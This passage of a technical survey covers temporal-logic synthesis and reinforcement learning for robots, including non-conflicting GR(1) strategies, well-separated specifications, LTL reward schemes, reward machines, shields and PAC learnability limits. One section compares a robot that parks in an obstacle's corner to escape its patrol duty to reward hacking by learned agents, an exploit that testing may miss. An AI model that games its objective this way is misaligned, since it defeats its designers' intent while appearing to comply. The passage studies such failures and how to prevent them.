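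pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A).

The strategy from Slugs fails this test. Once the robot has parked in LL for good, no continuation belongs to A.

No LTL formula can express this condition, so it cannot be added to the specification as another guarantee. An LTL formula cannot distinguish between two strategies by a trace they share, even if only one of them blocks the obstacle. For example, two strategies could produce a trace in which the robot stays in LL forever while the obstacle moves around the rest of the maze. One never leaves LL and so blocks the obstacle. The other does not block it, because the robot would have left LL as soon as the obstacle made a particular move, which it never did.

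The same is true of every trace in which the robot parks in LL. For each such trace, some harmless strategy produces it but lets the obstacle through as soon as the obstacle deviates from that trace. A formula that accepts every trace of every harmless strategy therefore also accepts every trace of the blocking strategy.

Expressing the condition requires a *branching-time* logic, which can refer to the different ways a run might continue. For a single assumption, Majumdar and colleagues write it as AG EF F_A, meaning that from every state the strategy can reach, some continuation leads to a state in F_A, the set that the environment has to keep visiting. The test for strong-cyclic plans has the same form, since the goal must remain reachable from every state the policy can lead to.

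To find such strategies, Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop inside the three loops of the GR(1) algorithm. The old inner loop accepts a waiting state if the robot can keep the play in states where some assumption is still unmet, even by parking forever. The new loop also requires a sequence of moves that the robot and the obstacle can make together to leave the waiting states towards the current goal. It ranks the waiting states by the length of this sequence, and the robot always chooses a move that lowers the rank. The obstacle may raise the rank again, but it cannot keep doing so forever if it fulfils its assumptions.

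The robot could still keep visiting both its goals while the obstacle stays in UR and fails to meet its own goals. The method checks for this and, where necessary, adds the obstacle's goals to the robot's. This does not make the original implication harder to satisfy, because "if A, then G" is equivalent to "if A, then both A and G".

For algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once, the additional loop does not worsen the bound on the running time. With N states, the general bound for d loops nested in this way grows as N to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded up, which is N² for both three and four loops. With m assumptions and n goals, the algorithm still needs on the order of m · n · N² basic operations. For algorithms that go through the states one by one, the new method has a worse bound than the old.

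The measured times did increase. Majumdar and colleagues ran both algorithms on larger versions of the maze, using a 2 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Columns × rows | Goals per player | Ordinary algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
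| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy in the third column blocks the obstacle, so these strategies are small partly because they do not carry out the patrol. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot could no longer block it. Both algorithms then produced useful strategies, but the new one was still slower. In the 3 × 20 maze, the new algorithm took 163 seconds and produced 6,000 states, while the ordinary one took 37 seconds and produced 3,926. In the 63 × 2 maze, the new algorithm took 54 seconds and the ordinary one took 2.

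A non-conflicting strategy only has to leave the obstacle one way to succeed, and the obstacle may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to LL to recharge before continuing to UR. The robot's strategy may let the obstacle reach UR but block its way back to the charger.

### Testing a specification for the loophole

An engineer can also check for the problem before synthesis. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. To test for this, a program keeps the assumptions but replaces all the system's requirements with one impossible goal, GF false. The system can then win the game only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from any state that the environment can reach, the environment is not well-separated.

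In the maze, the robot wins the new game by parking in LL, so the specification fails the test. The test does not include the robot's own step-by-step rules, so a specification may also fail because of a loophole that those rules already close.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, applied such an analysis to 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was a common problem. Their tools also compute a strategy that forces the violation and a smallest set of assumptions that makes it possible. For the forklift, this set would be the two assumptions about the station, neither of which looks suspicious alone. *Spectra* (2019) describes an editor that highlights such assumptions in the specification.

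A specification that fails the test may still have a controller that does not prevent any assumption from being satisfied. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert show how to synthesise such controllers in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, and also give faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

### Is the specification at fault?

Some researchers would blame the engineer for choosing a bad assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) give the simplest case in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, where the specification assumes F *out* and the system itself controls the signal *out*. The system can satisfy the specification by keeping *out* off forever, whatever else the specification demands. They conclude that an assumption should be something the environment can bring about, so that the system cannot make it false.

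D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, turn this into a rule for writing specifications. The controller must be unable to make the assumptions false from any state in the model. They prove that if a specification follows this rule, no controller that satisfies it will prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions, so the ordinary algorithm is safe to use.

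D'Ippolito and colleagues' own main example breaks the rule. A robot arm moves products between an oven, a drill and a press, and the specification assumes that raw products of two types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, a finished product returns to the start as a new raw one. The supply therefore depends on the arm, which can make the assumption false, and so satisfy the specification, by doing nothing. They recommend assuming instead that every product placed on the output tray eventually reappears on the input tray, which the arm cannot make false by staying idle.

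In that case the engineer had written down the wrong assumption, and the correction is clearly better. In the maze, however, whether the obstacle can reach its corners depends on the robot. The engineer could assume that the obstacle keeps visiting its goals unless the robot is in its way, but she would have to list every position where the robot blocks it. Bloem and colleagues consider D'Ippolito and colleagues' rule rather strong. Where two machines share a space, it is more practical to have the solver look for a non-conflicting strategy than to have the engineer remove every opportunity for blocking.

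### Comparison with learned agents

Learned agents can behave similarly. Suppose the robot learns to patrol the maze by trial and error and loses a point for every round it misses, except when the obstacle has also missed its round. If the robot parks in the obstacle's corner, it loses no points. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when an agent does well by the stated measure but doesn't do what its designer intended. The strategy from Slugs also fits this description, although it wasn't learned. In both cases, the robot doesn't have to complete its rounds if the obstacle misses its own, and the robot can make the obstacle miss them.

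Slugs analyzes a complete model of the maze, including every move by both players, so its analysis covers blocking if blocking can win. By contrast, a learner without a model discovers only what it happens to try. It may finish training and testing without ever parking in the obstacle's corner, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the reward has no loophole.

With a known model, the engineer can also rule the exploit out. She can prove that the system cannot force the assumptions to fail, or ask for a non-conflicting strategy and get either one or a proof that none exists. The learner's designer can penalise parking after seeing it, but that doesn't prove the learner has no other way to block the obstacle. Calculating rewards from whole histories doesn't help either, because a history, like a trace, doesn't show whether the obstacle could have got through.

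However, such a proof rules out only the failure it describes. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesised controllers for tasks that included making coffee and flying a small quadcopter, where an action such as planning a route may fail and need another attempt. One form of specification assumed that repeated attempts have fair outcomes and used extra memory to record that a completion was still due. Some of the resulting strategies satisfied their specifications but could enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal.

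Conner and colleagues therefore use a second program to check every finished strategy for deadlocks and cycles of this kind, and they do not install a controller if the program confirms that it has either. The program can check the whole strategy because a synthesised controller is a finite graph.

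## The first reinforcement learners with temporal logic objectives, 2014 to 2019

A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still run a formula's automaton, because the automaton reads only labels. From 2014, researchers used this to learn policies for temporal formulas by trial and error. Some turned the formula into rewards, and some changed the logic to make learning easier. Others first synthesised a set of permitted actions and let the robot learn using only those actions.

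### Three papers from 2014

Sadigh and colleagues based their rewards on the Rabin automaton's acceptance rule. For one pair (J, K), the learner gets a reward in every product state in K, a penalty in every state in J, and nothing elsewhere. With a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy should keep visiting K and eventually stop visiting J. If the automaton has several pairs, the learner starts over for each one, and a program then checks which of the resulting policies satisfies the formula. Their main theorem was that if any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, one of these runs will find such a policy.

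The robot is given its current cell, the labels that hold there and the available actions, but not the probabilities of each action's outcomes. It estimates these by counting outcomes as it moves. It uses the same counts in every automaton state, because its wheels are as likely to slip on the way to a as on the way to b.

In the first test, a simulated robot patrolled a 5 by 5 grid under the formula GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c. Its actions were unreliable. For example, "upper right" moved it right with probability 0.4, up with probability 0.4, and otherwise left it in place. The product had 150 states, and the learner took 120,000 random steps.

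The second test was a simulated road network with two sets of traffic lights and a product of 11,840 states. A fixed cycle of lights failed to keep the queues within the formula's limits. A policy calculated from a rough model of the traffic did better but still failed. After further learning on the simulated traffic, the controller often satisfied the formula, though Sadigh and colleagues give no success rate.

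Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, had a robot learn a model and plan with it. A state counts as known once the robot has tried every action there often enough to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. The planner merges all unknown states into one and treats reaching it as a success. The policy with the best chance of success therefore either carries out the task or explores. The planner recalculates the policy only when another state becomes known.

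With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. The number of steps needed is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and a time horizon T. The size of the automaton affects planning but not the number of samples, because the robot only has to learn how the building behaves.

Fu and Topcu assume that the robot knows all the states, actions and labels. It also needs an upper bound on T, the time the optimal policy takes to come close to its eventual chance of success. Since T depends on the unknown probabilities, Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and increasing it. The algorithm may also have to restart the robot in a random state if an action never seems to move it to a different state.

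Their guarantee required many samples even for a tiny problem. With eight states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps, although its policy was already optimal after 204,468. With ε = 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps, and its policy succeeded from the initial state with probability 0.22, compared with an optimal probability of 0.22445.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, assumed less about the states. Their learner needs only the initial state, upper limits on the numbers of states and actions, the actions available in its current state, and a positive number p_min that is no larger than any non-zero transition probability. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best chance of reaching a goal, and stops when the two are close.

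End components can prevent the upper bound from falling. Suppose the only passage from a leads to b with probability 0.8 and to c with probability 0.2, but the robot may also wait at a. The upper bound for waiting equals the upper bound for a, so if it starts at 1 it stays at 1, although the true value is 0.8. The algorithm therefore has to find the end components and treat each as a single state.

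The learner uses p_min to rule out an exit it has never seen, which it must do before deciding that waiting always leaves the robot at a. If p_min is 0.01, every possible outcome has at least that probability, and the chance of missing an exit in 459 trials is below 1 per cent. Brázdil and colleagues proved that their method also works for LTL, but their experiments used a version of the algorithm that knows the whole MDP.

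### A reward that leads to the wrong policy

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Sadigh and colleagues' theorem was false. (Omega-regular objectives are those that a Rabin automaton can express, including every LTL formula.) In their counterexample, a robot moves between four cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Start | g₀ |
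| Lower row | g₁ | b |

The robot has two actions. *Rest* keeps it in its cell. *Go* takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is

(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

so the robot has to settle in either the g₀ cell or the g₁ cell and never enter b. If it goes once and then rests wherever it lands, it succeeds with probability 1.

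The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁. Suppose the learner receives the rewards for the first pair. If it lands in g₁, resting there earns nothing but penalties, so the best policy is to leave and try again, even though *go* now leads to b with probability p. Let x be this policy's chance of settling in g₀. It gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it lands in g₁ and returns to the start with probability 1 − p:

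x = p + (1 − p)² · x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

With the rewards for the second pair, the chance of settling in g₁ is 1/(1 + p). If p = 0.5, both chances are 2/3. The learner enters the forbidden cell one time in three, even though it could complete the task every time. Raising the penalty or the discount factor does not help.

The successful policy satisfies the first pair on some runs and the second on others, but the learner has to use a single pair chosen before it starts. Sadigh and colleagues' proof assumes that one pair fits every place where a successful policy can end up. They left out the proof of this step because they thought it followed readily from the definition. Both their experiments used automata with only one pair, so neither could reveal the mistake.

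Adding the two reward functions does not work in general. A robot that alternated forever between a g₀ cell and a g₁ cell would earn as much as one that stayed in either, although alternating violates the formula.

Hahn and colleagues' second counterexample needs only one pair, with J empty. A cautious policy might be certain to make an accepting visit every ten steps, while a reckless one has a 0.5 probability of making an accepting visit at every step forever and a 0.5 probability of never making any. If each visit earns 1, the cautious policy averages 0.1 per step and the reckless one 0.5, so a learner with a discount factor close to 1 prefers the reckless policy. This happens because the reward depends on how often the visits occur, although the formula requires only that they never stop.

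### Limit-deterministic automata

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton so that they did not have to choose a Rabin pair in advance. This automaton has an initial part without accepting states and a deterministic final part. It can jump from the first part to the second only once, and the timing of the jump is nondeterministic.

For the four-cell task, the initial part needs one state, where the automaton stays as long as the robot stays out of b. From there the automaton can jump to *stay in g₀* or *stay in g₁*. Each of these accepts as long as its proposition is true and fails permanently once the proposition is false. The learner treats a jump as an extra action that changes the automaton's state but doesn't move the robot. The robot can therefore go, see where it has landed, and then choose which half of the formula to satisfy.

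In FOND planning, this kind of guess was unsafe because whether it was right could depend on later outcomes the policy did not control. In an MDP, the robot eventually remains in some end component with probability 1, so it can wait until it gets there and then jump if it can keep g₀ true there forever. Standard translations from LTL produce limit-deterministic automata that are suitable for this, though not all limit-deterministic automata are. They are also often smaller than Rabin automata. As Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while for many formulas a limit-deterministic one is only exponential.

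Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening also used limit-deterministic automata in 2018. Their automata could have several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often, and the learner earned a reward each time it reached a set it had not yet visited in the current round. They proved that the learner finds a policy that can satisfy the formula if one exists, a weaker result than finding the policy most likely to satisfy it.

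For the patrol formula GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, such an automaton needs only one state besides *failed*. The product state in the corridor then doesn't indicate which room comes next, so a policy with one fixed action there would send the robot to the same room every time. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, added a bit for each accepting set to record whether the robot had visited it, and reset the bits after each full round. This restored the memory that an ordinary automaton for the patrol would have.

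### Rewards that approximate a probability

Even with a limit-deterministic automaton, a learner may prefer a policy that takes accepting transitions often but might fail over one that takes them less often but is certain to continue. Hahn and colleagues solved this by making each accepting transition end the run with a small probability 1 − ζ. The learner earns a reward of 1 if the run ends this way and nothing otherwise. If accepting transitions continue forever, the run ends this way with probability 1, however far apart they are. The cautious policy is now worth 1 and the reckless one 0.5, which are their true chances of success.

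Because the reward is now the chance of reaching a single state, it can be maximised by ordinary model-free learning, which does not estimate transition probabilities. Q-learning, the best-known example, stores a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After a step to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. Here s is a product state, so the learner must observe the labels and run the automaton, but it needs no model of the building.

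A policy can still earn too much if it makes some accepting transitions and then fails. After k such transitions, it has already collected the reward with probability 1 − ζ^k. For k = 20, this is 0.18 when ζ = 0.99 and 0.02 when ζ = 0.999. Hahn and colleagues proved that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any larger ζ, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It is enough that

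(1 − ζ) · f < δ,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a policy settles into its final behaviour, and δ is the gap between the best policy's success probability and that of the best suboptimal one. If f = 20 and δ = 0.1, any ζ above 0.995 will do. But both numbers depend on the unknown MDP, so the user cannot calculate the threshold beforehand.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ below 1 works in theory. One of Hahn and colleagues' experiments shows why a small ζ may still fail in practice. The learner had to choose between two routes. One had many accepting transitions but ended in failure, and the other had none until it reached a place where they continued forever. The learner trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. With a small ζ, it estimated that both routes were worth 1, so it chose between them at random and succeeded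 half the time. With a larger ζ, it always chose the correct route, but its estimate for the wrong route fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

They tested the method on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, including both counterexamples. The learner's estimates agreed with those of a model checker that had full access to each MDP. The probability was 1 on the four-cell task and 0.823 on a small grid of slippery ice. These results support the reward scheme, but they don't show how well it works on large problems.

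Raising ζ delays the reward. With ζ = 0.995, a successful run makes 200 accepting transitions on average before it earns a reward. If a patrol takes 20 steps per round, that is about 4,000 steps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, identified this delay as the main drawback of the earlier method and changed the rewards to arrive sooner.

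*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoided the delay with two discount factors. In an accepting state, the learner earns 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In any other state, it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. If both factors are 0.99, a cautious policy that is certain to make an accepting visit every ten steps is worth about 0.10, less than the reckless policy's 0.5. If γ is raised to 0.99999 and γ_B stays at 0.99, the cautious policy is worth about 0.99 and the reckless one is still worth 0.5.

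Bozkurt and colleagues proved that as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching it much faster, the discounted total approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. An ordinary model-free learner then converges to a policy that maximises this probability. As with ζ, the proof doesn't specify which values are close enough to 1 for a particular building.

A maximum-probability policy also helps little when the task is impossible. Cai and colleagues consider a patrol in which obstacles surround room b, so every policy satisfies GF a ∧ GF b with probability 0. Their learner may depart from the formula but is penalized according to how far it departs, so it keeps visiting a. As in PDDL3, the user has to weigh violations against one another.

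This approach is still used. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, choose limit-deterministic automata because their acceptance rule converts naturally into rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses them, and describes turning Rabin acceptance into a reward as "difficult, if not impossible". A Rabin condition with a single pair is manageable because the learner doesn't have to choose a pair in advance. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives suitable rewards and discounts for that case, even when the learner faces an opponent.

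Other methods drop discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that any omega-regular objective can be translated into a long-run average reward without changing which policies are optimal. The reward depends on which transitions the robot has already seen. It is 1 at every step while the robot stays in what those transitions suggest is an accepting end component, so more frequent accepting visits bring no advantage. But this requires memory of the set of transitions seen so far, and with n possible transitions there are up to 2^n such sets. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work on average rewards.

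### Changing the logic

Michael Littman and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires at a random time. In ordinary LTL, as in the patrol example, G ¬c has probability 0 if every step carries the same nonzero risk of entering c. Suppose instead that G ("always") has a 1 per cent chance of expiring after each safe step. A policy with a risk of 0.001 per step then satisfies the formula with probability 0.91, and one with a risk of 0.01 does so with probability 0.50.

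Small errors in the estimated probabilities now cause small errors in the result, which makes the logic suitable for learning, but the user has to choose an expiry rate that suits the task. With the same rate, "eventually b" has only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting the 500 steps that a distant b might require. In 2023, Rajeev Alur and colleagues developed a related idea, discounted LTL, in which the user also decides how much the distant future matters.

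Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta introduced truncated LTL in 2017 for tasks that end. Its basic statements are numerical comparisons, such as "the distance to a is less than 1 metre". A trajectory's score, called its robustness, is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score for "eventually" is the highest over time, the score for "always" is the lowest over time, and the score for "and" is the lowest among its parts.

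Suppose the robot has to come within 1 metre of a and always stay more than 1 metre from c. If it gets no closer than 3 metres to a and 1.5 metres to c, the two parts of the task score −2 and 0.5, and the trajectory gets the lower score, −2. If the robot then gets within 2 metres of a without going nearer to c, the score rises to −1. The learner can therefore measure progress before it has ever completed the task. But while the robot is still far from a, moving slightly closer to c or further from it does not change the score.

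Li and colleagues reported faster learning in simulation with their method than with hand-written rewards, and they used it to teach a real robot to put bread in a toaster. Similar scores remain common in work with signal temporal logic, another logic for numerical measurements. These scores require someone to define a useful distance for every basic fact, which is easier for positions than for a fact such as "the customer has agreed".

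### From progression to reward machines

Some researchers who had worked on planning with temporal goals applied the same ideas to learning. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith used progression to teach one learner many tasks. After the robot visits a, the task F(a ∧ F b) becomes F b. F b can also be what remains of F(d ∧ F b) after a visit to d, or a separate task. Their learner keeps one policy for each formula that progression can produce, and uses every step of experience to improve all of them.

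The same four researchers introduced reward machines that year. A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives a reward on each transition. The coffee robot's reward machine has two states, *nothing pending* and *pending*, which correspond to the two values of the bit m in the earlier work on rewards for whole histories.

The learner used the machine in a new way. Suppose the robot successfully delivers coffee while no request is pending. It earns nothing, but the learner can work out from the machine that the same delivery would have earned 1 if a request had been pending, so it can update the values for both machine states. An ordinary learner that treated each pair of a robot state and a machine state as unrelated would have to try the delivery again after a request. The update works because the machine's state affects only the rewards, not what happens in the building. This is a stronger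 form of the sharing that Sadigh and colleagues used for their counts.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Q-learning on the product and with hierarchical learners, which learn a separate policy for each subtask. The method learned faster, and in small domains it found optimal policies, which the hierarchical learners sometimes missed. A hierarchical learner that finds the fastest way to a, for example, may reach it at a point far from b.

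*LTL and Beyond* (2019), by Alberto Camacho and the same four researchers, made reward machines a common format for several specification languages. A user can write a task in LTLf, LDLf, pure-past LTL or as a regular expression, and a program translates it into a deterministic automaton and then into a reward machine. The program can then solve the machine as a small planning problem and use the resulting state values to give the learner extra rewards for progress, without changing which policies are optimal. For the errand with a, b and c and a discount factor of 0.9, the state *a seen* has a value of 1, since b comes next, and *nothing done* has a value of 0.9. These values do not depend on the floor plan, so they do not help the robot find a.

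Reward machines remained in use; for example, the 2024 translation to average rewards produces one. LTL2Action (2021) built on progression instead. As Abate and colleagues explain, it feeds the progressed formula to a neural network, so a single policy can attempt tasks that were not in its training. The policy earns a reward only when the formula progresses to TRUE. A formula like GF a never does, because visiting a leaves it unchanged. DeepLTL (2025) handles such tasks with limit-deterministic automata, but it must build the whole automaton and search its accepting paths.

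Abate and colleagues combine the two methods. Their system builds only the automaton states that the robot reaches, and labels each with what remains of the task and what remains of the current round. For GF a, the second label is F a. When F a progresses to TRUE, the system records an accepting visit and starts another round. The policy takes these labels as input, so it can detect when two different tasks currently require the same action. Abate and colleagues report that the system succeeds on some specifications that were too complex for earlier systems.

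### Synthesis first, then learning

All these learners may violate the formula while learning. A robot that discovers that c is dangerous by entering it has already broken G ¬c, and in a real building it may not get another attempt. Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu avoided this in *Correct-by-Synthesis Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2015) by keeping the temporal formula out of the reward.

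In one approach, an engineer knows the possible moves of the robot and its environment but not how much reward each move will bring. A synthesiser first computes a *permissive* strategy, which may allow several actions in each state, all compatible with the specification. The robot then learns which of these actions brings the most reward, assuming that the environment may act against it.

For a safety formula such as G ¬c, the synthesiser can allow every action after which the robot can still avoid c forever, so the learned policy is the best of all correct policies. A formula such as F b is harder, because the robot can always put off going to b for one more step, but not forever. A fixed list of allowed actions cannot express this. The synthesiser has to rule out some harmless delays, which may exclude the policy with the highest reward. Wen and colleagues therefore guarantee correctness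 in such cases but not optimality.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, including Ehlers and Topcu, developed the safety case into *shielding*. A shield is a synthesised program that runs alongside any learner. It can either list the safe actions before each choice or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. It interferes only when an action would put the system in a state from which the shield could no longer guarantee safety.

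One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that has to keep each setting for at least three steps. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the open valve adds up to 2 litres per step. If the learner opened the valve at 95 litres, it would have to stay open for three steps and the level could reach 101, so the shield blocks the action. This requires only the maximum flow, not how much water people usually draw or how much energy heating takes, which the learner finds out for itself.

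Unlike any of the reward methods, the shield guarantees safety both during and after training. But the guarantee depends on the engineer's model of the danger. If the valve can add 3 litres per step and the engineer modelled a smaller inflow, the shield may let the tank overflow. The shield also needs accurate readings of the water level, just as the synthesised robot controllers relied on their sensors.

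Later shields relaxed some of these requirements. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues used probabilities to block actions much riskier than the safest one available, because in many environments no action is entirely safe. In 2025, Tiberiu-Andrei Georgescu and colleagues built shields from GR(1) specifications and repaired them during operation when the environment violated an assumption.

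## What planning and synthesis take as known, and what a learner cannot find out

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate how a policy will perform over an endless run, but a learner must judge from a finite number of steps whether the robot will stay out of c forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies which LTL formulas a learner can learn to satisfy within a number of steps fixed in advance. "Eventually b", "always avoid c" and "keep patrolling" are not among them.

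The standard is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the learner outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. N may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Learners that maximise discounted reward can meet this standard.

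Yang and colleagues also made the learner's job easier by giving it the labels of all the states and letting it return to the start at any time. Their result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without first reaching that state.

"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that there is some number H such that the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true. "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F b (b eventually holds) and G ¬c (c never holds) are not finitary, because however large H is, b or c may first occur after step H.

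### Staying safe forever

Suppose a robot must satisfy G ¬c and has two options. Action A is to stay in the corridor, where at each step it slips into c with probability p and cannot get out again. Action B is to dash for a sealed room. With probability 0.5 the robot reaches the room and is safe forever; otherwise it lands in c at once. The learner knows everything except p.

If p = 0, A satisfies the formula with probability 1. If p is one in a million, a robot that stays in the corridor will eventually slip, so A satisfies it with probability 0. B satisfies it with probability 0.5 in both cases.

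The robot now tries A 100,000 times without slipping. If p is one in a million, the probability of this is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.90, so the result hardly helps to tell the dangerous corridor from the safe one.

Suppose an algorithm must choose correctly with probability 0.95 after 100,000 trials. In the safe corridor, where the record is always clean, it must choose A at least 95 per cent of the time. In the dangerous corridor the record is clean 90 per cent of the time, and the algorithm must then behave as it does in the safe one, so it chooses A, the wrong action, with probability at least about 0.86. More trials don't solve the problem, since p could be smaller still. If p is one in a billion, the record is still clean 90 per cent of the time after 100 million trials.

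Mixing the two actions doesn't help either. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the safe corridor can switch to B on at most 20 per cent of runs, because half the runs that switch fail. In the dangerous corridor, only runs that switch can succeed, so the same policy succeeds with probability at most 0.1. The best policy there succeeds with probability 0.5.

If 100,000 trials pass without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3 in 100,000. That may be enough for a user whose robot runs for an hour, but whether "always" holds depends on whether p is exactly 0.

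A deadline removes the difficulty, as it did for the patrol. If the robot must stay safe for only 1,000 steps, A succeeds with probability 1 in the safe corridor and 0.999 in the dangerous one, so A is the right choice in both. To show that finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues turn each one into a reward problem with a fixed number of steps, which already had a suitable learning algorithm.

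Discounting works in a similar way. Suppose the robot earns 0.01 for each safe step, with a discount factor of 0.99, so an endless safe run is worth 1. A is then worth 1 in the safe corridor and about 0.9999 in the dangerous one, and B is worth 0.5 in both. The learner can settle on A without knowing whether p is 0. But discounting makes the problem learnable by changing which action is best in the dangerous corridor, where B was better under the original formula.

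The user may be happy with that change. If p is one in a million, A has a better than even chance of keeping the robot safe for up to about 693,000 steps, or eight days at one step per second. If she will switch the robot off before then, A is the better choice, and G ¬c was stricter than she wanted.

### From one formula to all the others

Yang and colleagues' proof starts with the formula F h and a pair of MDPs. In both, the robot starts in state g and has two actions. In one MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Each action otherwise leaves the robot in g. The other MDP swaps the two actions. In either MDP, a robot that always takes the action that can lead to h reaches h with probability 1.

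Until the robot leaves g, it has no evidence about which MDP it is in. Any policy's chances of reaching h in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy is close to optimal in both. A learner that has seen no exit can therefore only guess, and in at least one of the MDPs the guess is wrong at least half the time. The probability of seeing no exit in N trials is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the failure probability down to δ, the learner needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

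N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 trials if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The MDP has three states and two actions in both cases, so no bound that depends only on its size can be correct.

The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that decides it one way if repeated forever, but a departure from the pattern at any moment can still decide it the other way. For example, staying out of c forever satisfies G ¬c, but entering c at any moment violates it. Staying away from b forever violates F b, but reaching b at any moment satisfies it. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two MDPs with the pattern and the departure so that the probability of satisfying the formula equals the probability of reaching h, and the lower bound on N therefore carries over.

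They also ran several published learners, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, on problems with different values of p. In the simplest problem, p ranged from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when to stop training.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every MDP, so it doesn't imply that a learner will fail in a particular building. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas such as G ¬c in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They also note that learners with LTL objectives have worked well in practice, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have structure that makes learning possible.

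### Why rewards do not get round the theorem

Discounted rewards are learnable, but a user who doesn't yet know the transition probabilities cannot always translate a formula into them. A correct translation must ensure that, whatever the probabilities are, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation into discounted rewards can do this even for F b, and letting the rewards depend on the whole history does not help.

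Discounting can favour a quick, risky route over a slow, certain one. Raising γ can correct this, but how high it must be depends on the building. Suppose reaching b earns a reward of 1. The quick route reaches b immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, so it is worth 0.9. On the slow route, the robot has a 0.001 chance of reaching b at each step, so the route is worth about 0.09 with γ = 0.99 and 0.99 with γ = 0.99999. But if the chance is one in a million per step, the slow route is worth only about 0.09 even with γ = 0.99999. The reward schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues have the same weakness.

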